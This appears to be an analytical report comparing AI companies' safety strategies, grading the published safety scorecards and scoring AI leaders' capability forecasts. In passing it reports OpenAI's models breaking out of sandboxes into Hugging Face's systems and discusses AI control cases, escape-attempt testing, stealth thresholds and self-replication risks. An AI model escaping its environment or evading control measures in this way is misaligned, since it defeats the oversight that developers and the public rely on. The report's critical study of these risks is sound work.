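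*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests how slowly plans can follow foresight. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that in mid-2023 early results with reasoning models convinced him and a colleague that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetimes. They spent that night wondering how to alert people. OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases more than three years later. If his memory is accurate, he had plenty of notice, though a recollection is weaker evidence than a dated prediction, and OpenAI did write other safety policies in between.

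### OpenAI's proposed limits

Safety cases deal with one model at a time, so they are closer to an operating procedure than to a long-term plan. For the longer term, OpenAI's Pachocki suggested on 22 November that developers promise not to cross common limits until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, and OpenAI's Altman endorsed the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Pachocki thought AI might speed up its own development as soon as 2027.

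Altman and Brockman made a similar proposal eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

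They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a text has $N$ tokens, or pieces of words, and the model gave the $i$-th correct token a probability of $p_i$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a minimum that developers agreed not to go below.

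Perplexity is convenient because it is a single number that developers can calculate during training, but it depends on the text and on how a company divides it into tokens. Pachocki acknowledges that results are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system by letting the same model reason for longer, so OpenAI would also use other tests. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

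The proposal names a danger and outlines a trigger, and two of the company's most senior people signed it. It does not give the first limit, a starting date or a way to enforce the rule. Perhaps one company should not set the numbers alone, since the limits are meant to apply to everybody, but OpenAI could still say where it would stop if the others refused. It came close in September, when it said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. That position is clear, but it is not yet a trigger because it lacks a test for "safely".

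### Google DeepMind

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) is the most systematic of the three companies' technical documents. Members of DeepMind's safety team wrote it with Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, whose co-authorship gives it some authority. But it is a research paper, and the Future of Life Institute treats it as a research agenda rather than a strategy for keeping AGI under control.

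The paper divides the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, meaning harm that arises from many people and systems interacting without any one of them being clearly at fault. It concentrates on the first two. To prevent misuse, DeepMind would identify dangerous capabilities early and restrict who can use them. To address misalignment, it proposes training the model well enough that it is aligned, and using monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if it is not. This is close to the combination of alignment and control in Hobbhahn's plan.

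Safety cases would connect these defences to release decisions. A developer can argue that a model lacks the skill to cause the harm (an inability case) or that safeguards would catch the model if it tried (a control case). Inability cases are simpler but stop working as models improve, so a company that relies on them needs to have control cases ready before then.

The approach rests on five assumptions. The first four are that AI will keep developing through roughly today's methods, that there is no reason for progress to stop at human level, that very powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, and that AI might speed up its own development. The most important is that capabilities will grow fairly smoothly, without huge sudden jumps, as developers put in more computing power and research effort. Smooth growth would let researchers test their methods on one generation of models before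 relying on them for the next.

The assumption is that capabilities grow smoothly relative to effort, which doesn't mean they grow smoothly over time. If automated research sped up development, capabilities could follow the expected curve and still advance too fast for the safety team to keep up. A company could guard against this by committing to wait a minimum time between models, or to hold the next model until the safety team has reached a specified result.

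The paper defines AGI as a system at about the 99th percentile of skilled adults, well short of superintelligence. A team may reasonably choose to solve the nearer problem first. But the paper does not treat human ability as a ceiling for AI, so the period after the one it plans for might be short. It also leaves structural risks aside, which excludes most of the checklist's questions about who governs these systems and how to stop a small group from seizing power with them.

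DeepMind has extended parts of the approach since then, but the institute's July review listed no later strategy that covers the same topics. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, places AI research ability under misalignment and sets a threshold for severe harm. It also sets an earlier warning threshold for a model's ability to hide what it does (stealth) and to understand its own circumstances (situational awareness). OpenAI's framework has no equivalent levels. However, the institute could not tell which body at DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of executives.

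In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced that they were moving away from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering neural networks. They would instead use partial methods that help with specific safety problems, and measure progress on practical test tasks. This is relevant to Amodei's 2027 target because a leading team in the same field has lowered its aims. His target could still be met, since tools might detect most problems in a model without explaining all of it.

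### The three plans side by side

The table applies four checklist items. Its entries combine documents of different standing, so they are rather favorable to each company.

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two tiers of capability, described in words | High and Critical levels, and an alert that nobody answers during training | Thresholds for AI research ability and, earlier, for stealth |
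| Date | Interpretability target for 2027, and the Roadmap's non-binding goals | No date for the proposed common limits | No deadline in the 2025 paper |
| Fallback | Warn the world if alignment proves impossible | Halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards | Monitoring and access controls if the model is misaligned |
| Outside check | External review of some heavily redacted Risk Reports | Four outside groups, in a first phase | No independent audit of the framework |

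Resources are harder to compare. In August, OpenAI said it was increasing the computing power it spends on understanding how its systems reason, but The Free Press Journal reported no figure or share. OpenAI also committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The money helps the researchers who receive it, but it is little evidence of how much of its own staff time and computing power OpenAI reserves for safety when it also needs them for a product launch.

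### Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute says Meta has no strategy for keeping AGI under control. However, version 2 of Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, from April 2026, adds loss of control as a category of risk, with two scenarios in which critical control mechanisms fail. The framework also lists wider concerns, including models copying themselves or acquiring resources, and people losing the skills to oversee them, but Meta makes no binding commitment to assess or reduce these. More usefully, Meta promises to publish a description of how each frontier model should behave, including whether it should allow itself to be shut down, and then to report how well the model follows it.

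Zuckerberg's own essays address a different problem, the concentration of power. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), he argued that openly released models are safer because many people can examine them and no single group controls them. However, open release offers little protection against someone who removes a model's safeguards. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. That change is defensible for dangerous models, but Meta now needs another way to address concentrated power for any system it keeps to itself.

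xAI's main document is its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It contains numerical thresholds for a few dangers and a promise to shut down a system fully, if necessary, until the company has a more targeted response. This sounds firmer than much of what the larger laboratories have written. But the institute found no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release, and no test results on whether xAI's models can do AI research. It also found no sign that the company had continued its early work on long-term strategy. A numerical threshold does nothing by itself if staff can cross it and carry on.

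### Companies with no public strategy

Z.ai has not published a strategy for the existential risks of AGI. In the Future of Life Institute's previous survey, the company said it had no explicit strategy but was developing one, and by July 2026 it reported having an internal one. If both answers are accurate, the company has made progress that outsiders cannot assess. It endorsed the principles that models should reason in a way people can read and that developers should be wary of training methods that teach models to hide their reasoning.

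Z.ai could keep the details of its internal strategy private and still say who approved it, which dangers it covers and whether anyone outside the company has read it. The one safety team it described to the institute has more than ten technical staff and works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's restrictions. This is a small sign that the internal strategy may not yet have staff.

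Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no public strategy for these risks. Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and the company's security team, but this arrangement is for current products. Chinese government guidance calls for preventing loss of control, so both companies might reasonably expect the state to make the large decisions. But the guidance on this point is not binding and does not cover what a developer should do when a model fails a test. The institute's reviewers described leaving the matter entirely to government as "complete passivity".

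Mistral has signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but has not published its own framework or strategy. The reviewers say its leaders consistently play down extreme risks, which may explain the lack of a plan. The leaders could still publish what result would change their minds. Unless they do, outsiders can't tell whether they have made a considered forecast or not looked into the question.

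### No company gives a number

The Future of Life Institute also looked for a numerical bound on the risk that alignment or control fails, and found none at any of the nine companies. In interviews, some executives have given rough percentages for the chance of a catastrophe, but none of the companies has published a figure that it derived from evidence about its systems and safeguards and has committed to stay below.

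OpenAI's explanation is that each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity, so that safety cases cannot easily be as rigorous as they are in aviation or nuclear power. This is a good reason not to publish an overall figure that pretends to be precise. It is a weaker reason not to publish figures for particular safeguards. OpenAI already has its strongest models try to escape from its training environment. If they make $n$ independent attempts and none succeeds, the highest chance of success per attempt that is consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

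$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 3,000 failed attempts, the bound would be about 0.1% per attempt. It would apply only to the models and methods in the test, and a stronger model might escape by a method the test didn't include. But outsiders could see whether the bound was falling, and they could ask how many attempts a real model would get in a year. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand attempts would give the model roughly a 63% chance of escaping at least once.

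### Why the companies prefer research agendas

The companies justify research agendas with the objection described earlier, that nobody knows enough to commit to a detailed plan. Anthropic built its 2023 statement around not knowing how hard alignment is, and OpenAI made embracing uncertainty its first principle. Z.ai told the institute that the field was developing rapidly and that much about the solutions remained uncertain.

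Events in 2026 partly support them. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company says it concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone and reorganised its research systems. A detailed plan from 2025 that relied on sandboxes would have been wrong, and a company that stuck to it would have been worse off. DeepMind's interpretability researchers also changed direction because of what they had learned. But OpenAI made its change after models had reached another company's computers, and learning from failures is acceptable only while the failures are small enough to recover from.

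OpenAI's September guidelines show that companies can decide who can stop a training run without first resolving this uncertainty. Any company could adopt the reviewers' veto and the automatic pause now, before anyone has solved alignment.

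## How do the published scorecards work, and how far can they be trusted?

Several groups have published grades for AI companies that seem to replace days of reading the companies' frameworks, essays and research agendas. The best known are the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, the ratings by the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, and AI Lab Watch, a website run by one person. All three give the companies low marks, but they differ on which company ranks highest.

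### How the AI Safety Index works

The fourth edition came out in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute began by choosing 37 indicators, each covering one aspect of a company's conduct, such as whether outsiders can test its models before release. It kept 35 from the previous edition and added two, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

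The institute chose nine companies, mainly by their models' rank on a public leaderboard in April, and made sure North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. Its staff collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June. They also sent each company 35 questions about matters companies rarely disclose, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

Seven reviewers from universities and nonprofits then received the evidence. Each assigned grades from A to F, based on absolute standards, in the domains they knew about. In existential safety, an A requires a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards. A D means a vague or incomplete strategy, and an F means no credible strategy, or conduct that adds to the risk of catastrophe. The reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for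 each domain, then averaged the six domain grades for an overall score.

### A C+ with a D+ inside it

Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind received a D, and the other six companies each received an F. Anthropic's overall grade was a C+, the highest of the nine.

That overall grade hides most of the problem. On the American scale that the institute uses, a B+ is worth 3.3 points, a B 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3 and a D+ 1.3. Anthropic's grades for risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing average

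$$\frac{2.3+2.7+2.7+1.3+3.0+3.3}{6} = 2.55.$$

Anthropic's five grades other than existential safety average 2.8, a B-. If it had scored zero for existential safety, its overall average would have been about 2.33, still a C+. A company could therefore have no credible strategy for AGI and still get the best overall grade in this edition. The existential safety grade alone is a better guide to long-term planning than the overall grade.

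The institute reports Anthropic's score as 2.66, slightly above 2.55, apparently because it rounds letter grades down. A score of 2.66 is closer to a B- than to a C+. If the institute also rounds domain grades down, an F could mean any score from zero to just under 0.7, so the six Fs may hide real differences. For example, reviewers noted that Meta had started to engage with extreme risks but found little sign of this at xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral.

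Even the D+ is only partly a grade for planning, because the company's strategy is one of four indicators in the domain. The other three are its monitoring of models in internal use, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers. The reviewers placed the three leading companies above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers, even though none of the three had an explicit strategy. Between 2023 and May 2026, the institute counted 46 relevant publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba and none from the other four companies.

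Research matters to a plan because nobody can carry one out with methods that don't exist yet. But a company can publish 46 papers without deciding who may stop a training run, so a grade for strategy alone might well have been lower than a D+.

### How the grades have changed

The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies, and two more followed in July and December 2025. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta's grade rose from D to D+, while OpenAI's fell from C+ to C, Z.ai's from D to D-, and xAI's and DeepSeek's from D to F. Anthropic stayed at C+, Google DeepMind at C and Alibaba Cloud at D-. Mistral was added in July 2026. The institute describes the companies as consistently weak on existential safety.

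These changes are weak evidence about foresight, as xAI's case shows. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and xAI answered the previous survey but not this one. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally, an A instead of an F on that indicator would add 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. That would have raised xAI's overall score from 0.65 to about 0.72, just enough for a D-, so it would not explain the whole fall from a D. Reviewers also gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children. This is very serious, but it is not evidence about the company's plans for superintelligence.

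Military work now also counts towards the current harms grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the panel's criticism of this work is an assessment of changes in policy and does not show that military use by itself makes a model unsafe.

The index's D+ also does not reflect two important events. Its evidence stops before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July and before OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases in September.

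### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades only the companies' safety frameworks. The researchers scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit of 2024 against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, what protections it uses, and who is in charge. Scores range from 0%, for a subject the framework does not mention, to 100%, for one it covers to the highest possible standard. The researchers published their reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute a particular one.

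Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal without developing new practices.

Scores were especially low on long-term matters. The median score for protections against loss of control was 6%. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero for committing to look for unidentified dangers, and the other three scored at most 10%. This is a weakness in foresight, because a company that prepares only for known dangers is assuming there are no others. Every company also scored below 25% for stating, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept.

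Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will decide, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI substantially accelerating AI research. Version 3.0 kept the phrase but compared the acceleration only with "historical rates". The change leaves almost everything to the company's judgment, because it removed a benchmark that outsiders could have argued about with data.

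The researchers accept that flexible wording may suit companies that are still learning how to manage these risks. They think the current frameworks are more useful for a company's own learning than for helping outsiders hold it to account. Companies are entitled to publish such frameworks, but they shouldn't present them to the public as guarantees.

The study measures whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, which limits its use for comparing companies. A company can earn a high mark for defining a threshold even if it sets that threshold so high that no model reaches it until too late. G42 scored 38% for governance, against 12% for Google DeepMind, but G42 is not one of the companies with the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to write because they face less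 pressure to carry them out. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

Some of the scores are for policies that are no longer in force. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman started AI Lab Watch as an unfunded project with no ties to any organisation, according to *Introducing AI Lab Watch*. One of its categories covers whether a company is planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon and that safety turns out to be hard. This is closer to foresight than anything in the other two scorecards. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% in this category, Anthropic 14% and Microsoft 1%. OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek got zero.

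Stein-Perlman last updated the site on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. The scores therefore predate Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap and most of OpenAI's published planning. They are useful mainly as a record of how things stood in 2025.

In the discussion under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman admitted to not feeling great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 37% was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman argued that the numbers were much better than nothing and conveyed real information that a more cautious format would lose. That seems right for finding where companies differ, but a score of 26% does not mean that Google DeepMind had about a quarter of an adequate plan.

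### Where the scorecards disagree

| Company | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, existential safety | SaferAI, safety framework | AI Lab Watch, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | 34% | 14% |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | 33% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | 20% | 26% |
| Meta | D+ | F | 21% | 0% |
| xAI | F | F | 16% | 0% |

Google DeepMind comes first for planning on AI Lab Watch, third for existential safety in the index and fourth of these five in SaferAI's ratings. The rankings differ partly because the AI Lab Watch scores are almost a year older than the index, and partly because the graders looked at different things. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contained firmer commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release. The other two scorecards also cover research and test reports, where Google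 DeepMind is much stronger.

Small gaps between scores mean very little. If SaferAI's 65 criteria had equal weights, raising one score from 25% to 50% would change a company's total by about 0.4 points. Three such judgements would erase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. In the index, Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 are effectively tied.

The three scorecards agree that no company is doing well, but they share some source material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent verdicts would be. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also shared its evidence, and took its list of safety research up to July 2025 from Stein-Perlman. The institute's reviewers did their own grading, but a mistake in the shared material could affect more than one scorecard.

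### What the graders cannot see

The institute acknowledges that it relies on what companies disclose, that it cannot verify their claims, and that it is hard to distinguish a company with a poor strategy from one that reveals little. Safety culture is difficult to observe from outside. Companies also rarely publish how much they spend on protecting model weights, although this would help show whether leaders believe their own forecasts.

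A secretive company may therefore score lower than it deserves, and one that writes well may score higher. Suppose Marta Lind, the fictional chief executive, hires two good policy writers. Within three months they publish sixty pages of thresholds, job titles and review procedures, but Lind privately tells her managers that no training run will stop without her approval. Her score would go up even though her automated research would be as dangerous as before.

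Marking companies down for not publishing their plans is still partly fair. The public bears much of the risk and cannot rely on a plan it cannot see. Written promises have also become more costly to break, because California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. Unfortunately, the same law gives companies a reason to weaken their promises, for example by replacing "will" with "may".

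### Seven reviewers and no fixed weights

The institute keeps individual grades confidential and does not report how far the reviewers disagreed. If three reviewers grade a company's existential safety C, D and D, for example, the average is 1.33, a D+. Grades of B-, D+ and F produce the same average, even though those reviewers disagree much more. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic's D+ reflects agreement or disagreement. The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers.

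Some of the criticism is also about which research will work. One reviewer objected to relying mainly on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". Another doubted alignment as the main strategy, arguing that some of the worst harms so far came from models that were too eager to please their users. The companies should answer both points, but a company with a detailed plan could lose marks just because a reviewer distrusts its method.

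The alternative would be a fixed checklist, roughly what SaferAI uses, but companies can more easily satisfy a checklist on paper. The institute acknowledges that letting experts use their judgement makes it harder to keep their grades consistent.

### Mistakes in the index report

The report contradicts itself in a few places. Its tables give OpenAI a C, but the text of the results section gives it a C+. The C fits the way the institute grades the other companies, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. If the text is right, OpenAI's grade has not fallen since December. According to the text, no company exceeds a C- for existential safety, but the best grade in the tables is a D+. The report also lists nine companies after introducing them as "eight companies".

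None of this changes the general picture. The D+ is the safer figure to quote because it appears in both the main table and the separate table for the domain. But a report with visible errors in its headline results may also have errors among the hundreds of small factual claims in its appendix, so it is worth checking the original document before relying on one of those claims.

### A campaigner as examiner

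The Future of Life Institute runs public campaigns about AI, including the Pro-Human AI Declaration and Protect What's Human. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable. The index now includes an indicator for whether a company has endorsed that statement. A company trying to build superintelligence can hardly sign it, so the indicator measures agreement with the institute more than the quality of a company's plan. It affects the overall score by only about 0.07 points under equal weights, and it does not count towards existential safety.

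The Future of Life Institute's control over the evidence is a more serious concern. Its staff wrote the sheets that the reviewers read. These were supposed to supply facts, but the one on Anthropic's strategy included the opinion that the company had "arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race". Some reviewers also hold strong public views. David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that the institute published with the results.

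However, Anthropic came first despite that sentence, and the institute publishes its evidence with links so that others can check it. The most important finding for long-term planning is that none of the nine companies has published an explicit strategy for AGI. A company that had published one could easily disprove this by pointing to it, so the finding is much more reliable than the difference between a D and a D+.

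### Mistral's reply

Mistral objected to its last place, telling the news agency AFP that the index's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that he was very disappointed by the result and that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey.

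Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. A developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that is running on other people's computers, so measures designed for closed products may not apply. But Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release open models, and all three scored higher. Releasing open models also doesn't prevent Mistral from publishing the safety framework it promised at Seoul. Mistral arguably has a greater need for one than its closed competitors do, because it cannot recall a dangerous model after release.

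## How accurate have the leaders' predictions been?

The scorecards depend heavily on reviewers' opinions of a company's documents. Dated predictions leave less room for opinion, but few of the leaders' statements about the future are precise enough to check. The best-known one that can be checked, Amodei's forecast about computer code, was wrong.

The table covers predictions about what AI systems would be able to do. Amodei's words are from the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic's are from a blog post about its advice to the White House, which Ryan Greenblatt quotes in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Altman's are in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Pillay quotes Musk's 2025 forecast, and Intelligibberish's *AI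 Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) lists his later one without quoting it. Hassabis's phrase is in the Future of Life Institute's collection.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | "May" makes it impossible to score |
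| Amodei, March 2025 | Models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in "two years, three years, maybe four years", with "70 or 80 percent" confidence | March 2029 | Open |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Mid-2027, read generously | Open |
| Altman, October 2025 | "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
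| Altman, October 2025 | "a legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | Open |
| Musk, February 2025 | AI "smarter than all humans combined" around "2029 or 2030" | End of 2030 | Open |
| Musk, by March 2026 | AGI by the end of 2026, superintelligence by 2027 | End of 2026 and of 2027 | Open, with no agreed test |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AGI a "handful of years away" | None | Impossible to score |

### Ninety percent of the code

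If Amodei meant all professional programming, the forecast clearly failed. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt tested a more generous reading, that the forecast applied only to Anthropic. He estimated that seven months after the forecast, AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared codebases. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Including single-use scripts would bring the overall share closer to 90%, but most people don't count those as code a programmer writes. Anthropic had not published an official figure, so Greenblatt relied on public remarks and private conversations.

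The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Amodei later described the result differently. He told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". A careful listener could have roughly worked out the situation from this exchange, but journalists reported the first answer.

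Greenblatt expected AI to reach 90% between nine and fifteen months after the forecast, so Amodei was probably off by months rather than years. His failure to admit that he was wrong is more serious. Anthropic wants the public to believe what it says about how capable and dangerous its models are, and people have less reason to do so if its chief executive obscures the answer to an easy question.

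The second half of the forecast is harder to judge. In *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months*, AI Productivity marked it down in March 2026 because AI wrote about 25% of Google's code and 30% of Microsoft's. But the Google figure was from late 2024 and the Microsoft figure from mid-2025, so neither shows how much code AI wrote at the deadline.

### The research intern

OpenAI did better with its goal of building an automated research intern. On 6 September, it declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached this goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human labour.

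But OpenAI also reported in the announcement that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Agents also did very little high-level planning. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, defined what counted as meeting it, taken the measurements and published its own assessment.

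The definition may also have become easier to meet. According to a summary of Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, the company had planned an autonomous intern that could independently handle tasks of a few days. Working "under human direction" is a weaker requirement, though "independently" may have been the journalist's word rather than OpenAI's. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July that he would choose the company's latest model over a human intern for most tasks.

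Altman deserves credit for this forecast, though not full credit. He named a capability and a month almost a year ahead, and something close to it arrived on time. But he had only called it "plausible", so the forecast would have counted little against him if the intern had not appeared.

The goal for March 2028 is much harder. It is a system that could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). Pachocki described the dates as internal goals and said OpenAI "absolutely may be quite wrong about them".

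### How to score a forecast

The usual method is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by doing the same.

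Amodei gave no probability for the 90% forecast. Greenblatt suggests reading "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance that the forecast would come true by the end of the sixth month, which gives a poor score of $0.65^2 \approx 0.42$. But a well-calibrated forecaster who says 65% should be wrong about a third of the time, so one miss is only weak evidence of bad forecasting.

Only one forecast in the table has both a probability and a deadline. If Amodei's confidence in Nobel-level models was 75%, the forecast's Brier score in March 2029 will be about 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong. Even then, people will have to agree on whether a model is as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners "across a whole bunch of fields".

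The choice of examples can also distort a record. Suppose Marta Lind, the fictional chief executive, makes ten forecasts at 80% confidence and eight come true. Her average score is $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$, which is what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect at that level of confidence. Her publicity department quotes only the eight hits, which average 0.04, while a hostile columnist quotes only the two misses, which average 0.64. Both quote her accurately but misrepresent her record. Lists of AI leaders' predictions have the same weakness because they usually contain the ones that became famous.

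Hindsight makes the leaders' records even harder to judge. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019 he and his future co-founders foresaw that models would keep improving as spending on them rose to billions of dollars, and that within five years they would help people write code. The founding of Anthropic is some evidence that they believed this. But forecasters tend to remember the predictions that came true, and his account doesn't list the ones that didn't.

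Vague wording is the biggest obstacle to judging how accurate these predictions were. Greenblatt found that Anthropic had stated its forecast of powerful AI with different levels of confidence. In a 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Anthropic's formal submission to the White House said that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the blog post about the submission, "could" became "we expect". If "we expect" means 50% and "could" means 25%, a miss would give an error score of 0.25 for the first wording and about 0.06 for the second. Anthropic's error score could therefore differ by a factor of four depending on which statement is used.

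### Testing Anthropic's date

Greenblatt tried to restate Anthropic's forecast so that people could check it before 2027. He took "powerful AI" to mean systems that could do almost all AI research without human help, as well as most scientific work and most office jobs that people can do remotely. The forecast would be wrong if AI systems obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. In November 2025, he put the chance of the forecast coming true at about 6%.

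Greenblatt's forecast is bolder than a 50% forecast from Anthropic. Anthropic will score 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives in time, while Greenblatt will score 0.004 if it does not and 0.88 if it does (lower is better).

Anthropic had published almost no intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt worked backward from March 2027 to infer them. To stay on schedule, AI would have to make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times by June and five times by September, and automate their work almost fully by December. Greenblatt expected a speed-up of about 1.75 times by the end of 2026. The two forecasts differed enough that events in 2026 could show which was closer.

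The matter remains unsettled because people disagree about what has happened inside the companies. In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Greenblatt had written a year earlier that progress might speed up by about that much if engineers became ten times as fast. If both estimates are right, Anthropic has already passed the September milestone that he thought its forecast required.

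In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that AI caused so much of the acceleration. He thinks Anthropic has probably also given its researchers much more computing power for experiments. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times as fast, but he considers such figures implausible. At OpenAI, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using the newest AI rather than an older model. By Tadepalli's calculation, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, below even Greenblatt's modest forecast.

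Engineers' speed is therefore a poor test unless the companies measure it the same way. A better test would be for companies to publish lists of specific research tasks they expect AI to be able to finish by a given month. Greenblatt asked Anthropic and Amodei for forecasts like this in 2025, and offered to praise chief executives who made them.

### How outsiders have done

Comparing a leader's predictions with those of outside forecasters can show whether the leader's errors were avoidable. It is unfair to single out a chief executive for missing a development that nobody foresaw.

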